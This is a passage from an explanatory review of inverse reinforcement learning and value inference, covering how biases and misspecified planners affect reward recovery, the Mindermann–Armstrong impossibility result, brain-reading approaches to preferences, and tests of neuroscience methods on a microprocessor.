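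A similar problem can arise with a much simpler model. Suppose a flautist practises scales for 99 days to prepare for a concert on the hundredth. A model on which the flautist simply loves scales predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A second model correctly identifies the concert as the goal but wrongly predicts three days of rest, so it gets only 97 days right. Choosing the more accurate model therefore gives the wrong values. The mistake would become obvious only if something unusual happened, such as the organisers cancelling the concert on day 50. The goal makes a visible difference on a smaller share of days as the plan gets longer.

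An experimenter running a recovery test should therefore never use predictive accuracy to choose between versions of an extraction procedure. If Shah and colleagues had chosen by predictive accuracy, they would have picked the version that recovered almost nothing.

### Biases that reveal what an agent wants

Chan and colleagues used exact calculations instead of a neural network in their smallest worlds, 20 of which they generated at random. In each world, three states had a reward that could take four values, giving the 64 candidate reward functions. The biases they gave the agents included misjudging how random the world is and judging an experience by its best moment instead of its total.

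When the observer knew the bias, a biased agent could reveal more about its rewards than a rational one. This happened at one or more strengths of every type of bias except distorted perception of gains and losses. The most informative agent was a strong optimist. The second saw likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable, treating a 90% chance as about 56%. The third was moderately noisy.

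The comparison somewhat favours the biased agents because Chan and colleagues chose the most informative strength of each bias after seeing the results. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The experiment therefore shows that a known bias can help inference, but not how often a typical one does.

A rational agent may do the same thing whatever its exact values are. Suppose a sandwich van is worth 0 and a noodle bar is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4. A rational diner always goes to the noodle bar, so watching the diner doesn't show which of the four numbers is correct. A noisily rational diner with β = 1 goes there 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, respectively. An observer who knows the diner's exact frequency can work out the value. This is harder with a limited number of lunches. Telling 3 from 4 with odds of 20 to 1 would take about 175 lunches on average.

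Systematic biases can be informative in the same way. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a rational agent detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A myopic agent goes to the nearer reward only if it is worth 1, so its path reveals that reward's value. In another grid, a rational agent moves away from the hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimistic agent risks falling in to reach the larger one.

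The largest differences appeared in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping to a target speed. The four candidate reward functions differ only in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who cares only about the next few steps has a short planning horizon, and the observer knows its length.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Share of return obtained |
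|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned practically nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged between the two cars under all four reward functions. The observer's log loss was about the same as from guessing among the four candidates (ln 4, or 1.386). With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed would swerve off the road to overtake instead.

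The size of the log loss indicates how the behaviour divided the four candidate reward functions. If two lead to overtaking and two lead to merging, the observer is left with two equally likely candidates, and the log loss is ln 2, or 0.693, close to the figure for three steps. If one leads to overtaking and three lead to merging, the average log loss is three quarters of ln 3, or 0.824, the figure for five steps. The short-sighted driver was more informative because of where the four candidates' weights on speed happened to lie. If the weights had all been low, or all high, the candidates might have produced identical behaviour at every horizon.

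The two right-hand columns come from a different method, which returns a single estimate of the reward weights. Chan and colleagues started its search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, so the similarity of 0.999 is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. At seven steps, the search still drifted far from the true weights, but planning with the estimate obtained 86% of the possible return. This is another case in which badly wrong values produced a usable plan.

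### The wrong bias can be worse than no inference

An informative bias helps an observer only if the observer knows about it. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that treated every agent as noisily rational, with β set to 10. In the random worlds and the driving simulation, this assumption reduced accuracy by far more than accuracy varied between correctly modelled biases. The observer's log loss was often higher than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether.

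In the earlier lunch example, the walker ignored a noodle bar six blocks away, and an observer who assumed noisy rationality put 95% of the probability on the wrong utilities after one walk. Each repeat of the same walk multiplies the odds against the true utilities by 20. After three walks, those odds are about 8,000 to 1 and the observer's log loss is 9, compared with 0.69 for someone who saw no walks.

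Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. An observer could even confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a steep discount rate, and keep most of that advantage.

The direction of the error can matter, however. If the observer thinks the lunch walker looks three or four blocks ahead instead of five, the van is still the only place in sight, so the odds correctly stay even. Assuming six blocks is as bad as assuming no horizon at all. An approximate bias works when it predicts the same choices as the true one in the situations the observer sees.

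Someone testing a value-extraction specification may therefore not need to include the exact planted bias in the list of decision algorithms, as long as the list contains a similar one. The experimenter can check this by leaving the planted bias's exact strength off the list and measuring how much the result changes.

### How small an error can do damage

Experiments can only sample a few biases and worlds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) poses the general question of whether a slight error in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred rewards.

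Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard assumptions tolerate when the observer has unlimited data. The assumption that the agent is perfectly optimal tolerates none, while the assumption that it is noisily rational tolerates a wrong β. For example, an observer who thinks β is 1 when it is 2 infers utilities twice as large, which express the same preferences. If the observer needs only the agent's best policy and not its full ranking of policies, the noisy-rationality assumption tolerates any planner that has some chance of taking each action and takes the best actions most often.

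This fits the experiments. Someone who goes to the better lunch place only 60% of the time, for whatever reason, still reveals which place is better, though an observer who assumes β = 1 would estimate the difference in utility as 0.4 even if it was really 3. The lunch walker, however, goes to the worse place most often, so the observer could get the order wrong.

No standard assumption is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the possible error as a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

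An observer that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and still get its preference backwards. Suppose a worker can go straight home, which is worth 0, or visit a gym, which brings one reward immediately and another a day later. The worker multiplies the later reward by 0.90, but the observer thinks the factor is 0.92. The worker's choices suggest that the gym is worth 1 in total. The observer could explain this with a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or with a reward of −91 now and 100 later, because −91 + 0.92 × 100 = 1. With the worker's real discount factor, the second pair is worth −1, so someone with those rewards should go home.

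The example depends on large rewards that nearly cancel out. Had the observer assumed a discount factor of 0.901, the later reward would have to exceed 1,000 to reverse the preference. If no reward can be larger than 10, an error of 0.02 in the discount factor shifts the total by at most 0.2, and the gym stays ahead. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards may remove such pairs, but the restricted set must still contain the agent's true rewards.

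False beliefs about the world have similar effects. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, on which an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up-right or down-right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give 1 on average, so an agent that thinks the floor is slippery will go right under either function. On a dry floor, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

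Preferences are also hard to infer when the agent is nearly indifferent. With β at 1, an agent with utilities of 0.04 for noodles and 0.01 for a sandwich chooses noodles 50.7% of the time. Negating both utilities lowers this to 49.3%, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies could reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding small utilities does not solve this in general, because two large reward functions can also be nearly identical yet rank policies in opposite ways.

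### Reasons to expect smaller errors in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found a way for a tiny bias to cause a huge error, but it requires an adversary who alters the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They then proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed planner:

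expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the agent gets into. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the reward. The main condition, called strong log-concavity, requires c to be above zero for every choice. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never lead them to switch to vanilla.

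The lunch walker violates this condition because making the noodles better has no effect on a walker who does not consider them. This means c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when the condition holds, that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, and that it relies on the numerical distance between rewards, which can be misleading.

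The theorem is also more informative about the trend than about the size of the error. Hong and colleagues derive a separate limit on D for a discount rate that is wrong by a given amount. That limit is 100 with five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed rate of 0.95 and a true rate of 0.90. By comparison, D is only 4.5 between an agent that takes one of two options 99% of the time and one that takes it 1% of the time.

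Their experiments are therefore the better evidence. In three small grids, the agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearby one worth 1. Hong and colleagues made the agent increasingly short-sighted or overconfident that its moves would succeed, while the observer kept assuming it was noisily rational. The error in the inferred value rose gradually. They saw the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

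Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Unusually for a test on humans, the correct answer is known, because the rules of the game set where players should land (assuming they were trying to). The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the observer's assumptions step by step from near-perfect play towards that program. The inferred landing position became steadily more accurate. The steady improvement is the informative result, because the inference was bound to be accurate at the end, when the observer's model and the imitation were the same.

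Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so large rewards could not cancel each other out as they did at the gym. The worst cases of Skalse and Abate are therefore compatible with the smooth curves of Hong and colleagues. An experimenter who plants simple utilities will probably see errors shrink as the assumed planner improves. They should also plant some utilities with costs now and benefits later to find out whether errors still shrink.

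### Methods that assume less about the planner

Recent methods try to avoid assuming one planner for all behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that receives ordinary demonstrations, then asks for demonstrations about particular features of the task. People attend to different things in the two cases, so the method fits separate rationality settings for each while keeping a single reward function. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates a person's limited attention, whereas standard methods would treat its effects as noise.

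In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer reward functions without modelling the planner. For each agent, the experimenter states only an upper limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all the agents stay within their limits. Each new agent may shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the agents can correct one another even if none of them performs well overall.

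In the lunch example, the two candidates are the true utilities (4 for noodles, 1 for a sandwich) and their mirror image. One walker goes to the van, which falls short by 3 under the true utilities and by 0 under the mirror image. Another walker starts elsewhere and goes to the noodle bar, which falls short by 0 under the true utilities and by 3 under the mirror image. If the experimenter allows the first walker a shortfall of up to 3 and the second a shortfall of up to 1, only the true utilities remain. If the experimenter swaps the two limits, only the mirror image remains. By setting the limits, the experimenter decides whose behaviour to trust without specifying why an agent errs, and the method cannot detect limits that are wrong.

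The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each agent knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The best route under the inferred rewards fell short by 0.389 with one agent, but by only 0.043 with all 20. The shortfall for a standard method related to noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method kept assigning reward to what most agents did, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 agents were doing the wrong thing.

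This score is a flawed measure of recovery because rewards that are equal everywhere make every route equally good and would score a perfect 0. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues guard against this by choosing, from the remaining rewards, those that best separate the agents from a deliberately poor policy. The score still measures only how good the best route is under the inferred rewards, not whether they rank the other routes correctly.

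A second experiment applied the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made mistakes with the others. The researchers checked how often the inferred values favoured a correct answer over one with at most one mistake. The standard method's values did so 32% of the time on average, less often than the 50% for a method that values all answers equally. The new method's rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five.

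Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues note that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually. In a recovery test, the experimenter can calculate each agent's shortfall from the planted values. Using this to set the limits would make the test easy to run but too favourable, because it gives the method information about the answer. In a fairer version, somebody who has not seen the planted values would set the limits, and the results would include how far off those limits could be before the set excluded the true utilities.

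## Can agents with different values behave identically, and does reading their internals settle which is which?

The methods in the previous section all relied on an assumption about the planner, even if it was only an upper limit on the agent's mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that no method can infer values from behaviour without such an assumption, even given the agent's complete policy.

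### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose an agent goes to the noodle bar when it is open and to the sandwich van when the bar is closed. A second agent has a reward function that gives 1 for going hungry and 0 for eating, but its planner ignores that function and always returns the rule "noodle bar if open, otherwise van". The two agents behave identically. The same construction works for every policy and every reward function, which completes the proof.

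Mindermann and Armstrong add that any planner that can produce the observed policy does so under some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced that policy.

Working with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The probability of a policy π given a reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Somebody has to supply P(p), the prior probability of each planner, before behaviour can count as evidence for any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

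Here are five explanations of the lunch agent, whose planted utilities are 4 for noodles, 1 for a sandwich and 0 for a locked door.

| Explanation | Rewards | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Noodles 4, sandwich 1, locked door 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the lunch rule whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 for following the lunch rule, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward |
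| Anti-greedy | −1 for following the lunch rule, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward |
| Negated | Noodles −4, sandwich −1, locked door 0 | Picks the lowest reward |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each copies the whole policy into either the planner or the reward function. An AI that served the agent according to the indifferent pair would have nothing to do. An AI that used the greedy pair would help the agent keep doing exactly what it does now, including its bad habits. An AI that used the anti-greedy or negated pair would keep the agent away from noodles.

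### What a wrong choice could cost

To measure the possible harm, Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem that Tom Everitt and co-authors proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy π that the AI follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where Reg is regret. In words, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the AI's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible.

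Suppose the AI has to order one of two dishes, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2, when the AI orders a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Always ordering the same dish risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and the theorem implies that no other policy can guarantee less. The guarantee gets weaker with more options. With ten dishes, a random choice has an expected regret of 1.8 if one dish is worth 1 and the rest are worth −1.

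### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, is not enough to infer an agent's values from its behavior.

A program can turn the shortest pair of planner and rewards that produces the agent's behaviour into the indifferent pair. It runs the planner on the rewards to get the policy, puts that policy inside a planner that ignores rewards, and adds a reward function that is 0 everywhere. If these steps take 200 bits to write, the indifferent pair is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest pair, however complicated the agent is. Similar steps produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Negating any pair takes only two minus signs, so a pair and its negated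 counterpart have nearly the same length.

As before, the programming language matters, since a contrived one could encode the true pair as a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c bits, and reasonable if c seems low. Most standard languages should qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

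However, an explanation within 200 bits of the shortest pair can still be very improbable, because a prior that halves with every extra bit reduces the odds by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ over 200 bits. If the true pair were the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the prior would favour it over the degenerate pairs. One critic of the theorem considers this possibility open, and adds that the argument, if it worked, would count against simplicity in physics too. A universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens also fits every observation.

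Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair for a human is much longer than the degenerate ones. For example, it would have to record how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. It would also contain judgements that differ between people. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people who considered a well-known puzzle about risk disagreed about which answer was rational. Asking the person does not resolve this, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The critic replies that none of this shows that anything shorter than the true pair generates the same behaviour.

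The critic may well be right about a synthetic agent, because the experimenter wrote the short planner and short utility function that generate its behaviour. A preference for simplicity could therefore work on synthetic agents but fail on people.

The negated pair is a problem even if the critic is right about the others. In the earlier comparison of four explanations of the cake-and-salad agent, minus signs made the negated explanation four symbols longer than the planted one because the language recorded utilities. If the language recorded disutilities instead, the planted explanation would need the minus signs, and simplicity would favour the opposite values.

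### Assumptions that no observation can supply

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer has to add *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the rewards or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation alone. Examples are "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some of these assumptions.

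Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that the person chose perfectly and knew something the observer did not. Rawat and Rust explain that econometric models still arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities as IRL, the one for noisy rationality. Suppose a diner values noodles at 2 and a sandwich at 1, but goes to the sandwich van on 27% of days. The observer's records are the same whether those trips were mistakes or the van had something special on those days. If they were mistakes, the diner loses an average of 0.27 in value per lunch. If the van had something special, the diner loses nothing, and an assistant that prevented the trips would do harm.

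The number of assumptions an algorithm would need is an empirical question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough. Once the algorithm had a rough model of what a preference is, it could learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that an algorithm can't generalise from a few examples of each. Anchoring, for instance, may have more in common with a taste than with hindsight bias. Unless the algorithm already understood what a preference is, it would also treat a psychology paper as mere behaviour, a case of somebody typing certain words. A more intelligent algorithm would have the same difficulty, because the examples don't make the categories clear.

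In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests reducing the number of assumptions by comparing what people do with what they approve of. The smoker lights up but disapproves of doing so. If the same preferences produce both responses, the difference must come from bias. The comparison still requires assuming that the preferences are the same and that the disapproval is less biased than the smoking.

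### What more environments can reveal

Some ambiguities, such as the scale of the utilities, are harmless. Others matter but disappear when the observer watches the agent in different surroundings.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that can go home or buy a gym membership. If it buys the membership, it can then either go home or exercise, which is unpleasant but has benefits a day later. The table shows the paper's rewards and an invented alternative, in which the agent likes owning a membership and mildly enjoys exercise but suffers from it afterwards.

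| Reward function | Buying | Exercising | After-effects | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate's example | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Invented alternative | 1 | 2 | −6 | 0 |

Suppose the agent is a Naive hyperbolic discounter with k at 1. With the original rewards, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys one. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. With the alternative rewards, buying a membership and going home is worth 1 at the start, and exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 once the agent has bought it. The values that guide its choices are therefore the same under both sets of rewards. With β at 1, both versions of the agent buy a membership 73% of the time, and exercise 27% of the time after buying one.

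A helper that planned without discounting would need to know which version of the agent it was helping. The original agent should buy a membership and exercise, for a total of 13. The alternative agent should buy one and go home, because exercising would reduce its total from 1 to −3. This example is more troubling than the worst cases in the previous section, which needed an error in the assumed discount rate and large rewards that nearly cancelled out. Here the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts, and the rewards are modest.

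Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length. In these environments, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but calls for different behaviour under another form of discounting. The only exception is when the two forms of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. The result covers Naive and Sophisticated agents, as well as resolute agents, which stick to their original plan when their preferences change. Even unlimited data from the same environment would not distinguish the two reward functions, because the observed agent behaves identically under both.

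A second environment can help tell the two agents apart. If the after-effects came one day later, exercising would be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the original agent and 2 − 6/3 = 0 to the alternative one. After buying a membership, the original agent would exercise about 0.25% of the time and the alternative one 50%.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for choosing such environments. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity for a noisily rational expert. Changing the environment can be much easier than collecting more demonstrations, for example when a robotics lab alters the friction of the objects its robots handle. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the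 reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. In experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

The method assumes the expert is optimal apart from noise of a known strength. If that is wrong, its guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Choosing environments therefore reduces uncertainty about the rewards only once someone has specified the planner.

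An agent that picks the best option according to u and one that picks the worst according to −u make the same choice in every town, so no environment can distinguish them. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this ambiguity worse than the others because watching an agent do many different tasks may not resolve it.

### Known utilities and unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows an agent's utilities may still be unable to predict what it will do in new surroundings. Their example is a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. The observer sees the patients' blood pressure and the results of each treatment. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level.

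Two causal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment A would succeed in 20% of these patients and treatment B in 80%. In the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will prefer.

Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, the new situation must have been common in the old data. Suppose that 90% of the original patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that among them B succeeded in 80% of cases and A in 30%. Even if B failed in all the remaining patients and A succeeded in all of them, B's overall success rate would be 72% and A's would be 37%. A competent AI that wants its patients to recover will therefore not choose A.

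A specification might recover the planted utilities perfectly and still predict the agent's behaviour in a new town badly, because it got the agent's beliefs wrong. A recovery test that uses predictions to check an answer should therefore score beliefs and utilities separately.

### Does reading the brain escape the theorem?

The theorem is about policies, but Ku's procedure also receives a causal model of the brain, which gives it evidence against several of the rival explanations. Suppose the lunch agent's brain stores a number for each dish and compares them. The indifferent and greedy pairs don't explain the cells that do this, so they do badly on Ku's requirement to explain as much of the brain as possible. The anti-greedy and negated pairs do badly on Ku's requirement of instrumental rationality, because they describe an agent that always does what it wants least.

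The greedy pair describes an agent whose only goal is to follow its own policy. Such an agent always achieves its goal, so it looks perfectly rational, and charity alone would favour this interpretation. Rejecting it requires evidence about the agent's internal workings.

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would help only with a function that translates the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong responded by distinguishing three levels of access to an agent. *Black-box* access reveals what the agent would do in every situation. *White-box* access also reveals the algorithm behind this behaviour. *Structured white-box* access adds labels that identify which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences and so on.

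Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to the algorithm but not to the labels on its parts. Suppose an algorithm has two modules that both receive observations and send signals to a third, which selects actions. An interpreter could call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and the diagram would look the same. An interpreter could also treat the first two as wires and count everything else as the action selector. This recreates the indifferent planner inside the brain, and the description is shorter because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and another begins.

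Armstrong would exclude such labels by adding assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Ku's criteria of coherence and rationality serve a similar purpose.

One reader objected that preferences might make an algorithm easier to describe. An observer who knows what each hockey team wants can easily describe how everyone's play will change when the teams switch ends for the second period. Armstrong doubted that dividing an algorithm in the way that best simplifies it would also separate its preferences from the rest, but agreed that the question deserved empirical study. If the reader is right, Ku's compression requirement could pick out preferences with less help from charity.

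Ku's procedure therefore escapes the theorem in that it uses evidence the theorem leaves out, but it also contains a normative assumption as Mindermann and Armstrong define it. It rejects the negated pair because that pair makes the agent irrational, and no brain recording shows that the agent is rational.

Ku's comments suggest a defence of this assumption. Ku is a functionalist, which here means that a physical state counts as a belief or preference if it plays the right role. Ku specifies these roles using Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, the rationality requirement is part of what "preference" means. A state that always steered someone towards noodles could not be a dislike of noodles, so describing the person with the negated pair misuses the word.

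This defence is convincing for the negated pair, since hardly anyone would say that a person who reliably seeks out noodles hates them. It is weaker for the cake-and-salad agent, where charity favours the debatable reading that the agent simply likes visible cake more. Here the definition would settle by stipulation a question many people consider open. An experimenter can test how much the answers depend on the rationality requirement by repeating the recovery test with a stronger and a weaker version. If an answer changes, it depends on the requirement as well as the brain.

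### A better explanation for whom?

A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk about the project doubted that anyone could read values from a brain alone. A simple thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Nobody can infer the thermostat's goal from the spring, because the switch may be connected to a heater or an air conditioner. If the switch closes when the room gets cold, a heater will keep the room warm, but an air conditioner will make it colder. The commenter thought that human desires similarly depend on how the brain interacts with its surroundings.

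Ku replied with the account of reference described earlier, on which a brain's thoughts are about the outside world only if interpreting them that way better explains how the brain works. On this view, if a thermostat has a goal at all, that goal is about its spring, no matter what the switch is connected to.

The commenter accepted this but asked who the explanation was supposed to be better for. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict which button a person will press without using the concepts of belief and desire. It wouldn't need Ku's explanation, so the commenter would want to tell it to model people by their own standards of what counts as a belief or desire.

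Ku's code contains such standards, including compression, coherence and rationality, so even that being could apply them. But it would have no reason to care about the result unless its goal was to satisfy people, not only to predict them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour better, from a "preference stance", which they take to find out which preferences to satisfy. Predicting behaviour well does not guarantee identifying the right preferences to satisfy, and the commenter's question is about who sets the standards for identifying them.

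A recovery test could include a control based on the thermostat example. The experimenter would place the same simple brain in two worlds, one where lighting a certain cell brings noodles and one where it brings a sandwich. If the brain does not represent anything outside itself, Ku's theory implies that the code should return the same values in both worlds. The commenter's view implies that the values may differ. The experimenter therefore has to choose between these theories before deciding which answer counts as correct.

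### Two agents with the same choices and opposite values

An experimenter can test directly whether a procedure learns anything from an agent's workings by running it on two agents that make the same choice in every situation. One agent, the maximiser, stores 4 for noodles and 1 for a sandwich, and its circuit selects the larger number. The other, the minimiser, stores −4 and −1, and its circuit selects the smaller number. Both choose noodles, but the experimenter treats the stored numbers as the utilities planted in each agent, so the two agents value the dishes in opposite orders.

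A method that uses only choices has to give the same answer for both agents. If it ranks the two dishes, its ranking will be right for one agent and wrong for the other, so it will score exactly 50% across such pairs.

A procedure that reads the circuits can tell the agents apart, because they respond differently to a change in a stored number. Adding 4 to each agent's number for noodles leaves the maximiser with a choice between 8 and 1, so it still chooses noodles. The minimiser now chooses between 0 and −1, so it switches to the van.

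Ku's procedure might still return the same values for both. It can translate a stored −4 as a utility of 4, which makes the minimiser perfectly rational. Suppose the scoring rule from the cake-and-salad example applies, with w as the weight on rationality, and reversing the two signs takes two extra symbols. The procedure then returns the minimiser's planted values only if w is below 2.

This might not be an error. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost function, and nobody thinks these programs dislike what they pursue. The minimiser's circuit is the same whether its numbers are utilities or costs, so only the experimenter's label makes them utilities. Reading the internals reveals a real difference between the two agents, but it doesn't show that they want different things.

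A fairer test uses the stored numbers for something besides choosing. Suppose two agents both store −4 for noodles and −1 for the alternative, and both choose the smaller number. Each also has a review circuit that checks its choices without affecting them. The first agent's circuit records a mistake whenever the agent doesn't choose the smaller number, so it never records one, and the numbers look like costs. The second agent's circuit records a mistake whenever the agent doesn't choose the larger number, so it records one at every lunch, like a smoker who regrets each cigarette. The circuits are evidence that the first agent likes noodles best and the second likes them least, although both eat the same lunches.

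With twenty such pairs, a procedure that guessed which agent was which would get them all right about once in a million attempts. The experimenter would also need to vary the wiring from pair to pair, so that the procedure could not succeed by recognising one particular circuit.

Charity alone doesn't determine what the second agent values. Its choices are rational if it likes noodles, but then its review circuit marks every good decision as bad. If it dislikes noodles, the circuit is correct and the choices are irrational. The result depends on how much weight the procedure gives to rationality in choice and to rationality in review. If the review circuit counts as one of the reflective standards that Ku ranks above first-order desires, the specification should imply that the second agent values the sandwich more than the noodles it eats every day.

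## How do methods that read mechanisms fare on systems whose workings are known?

The maximiser and the minimiser had circuits simple enough to read from a diagram. Brains and large neural networks are too complex for that, so researchers study them with general methods for finding structure in activity. To check whether these methods give correct answers, researchers must try them on a system whose workings are already known. The closest evidence comes from a computer chip and from language models in which researchers planted objectives or preferences.

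### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Others had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, so a simulator could record the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for real play, so the chip only started each game.

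A satisfying answer would have resembled what computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers from small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

| Method | What it returned | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type |
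| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games | Transistors carry out simple operations, not games |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few responded strongly to the latest pixel's brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
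| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator, which holds results, does affect the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

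Most of these results are accurate measurements, but none of them leads to the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers. The other 385 transistors, for example, mattered for only one or two of the games. Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. A transistor in an adder may matter to one game because the other games don't need that adder while they start.

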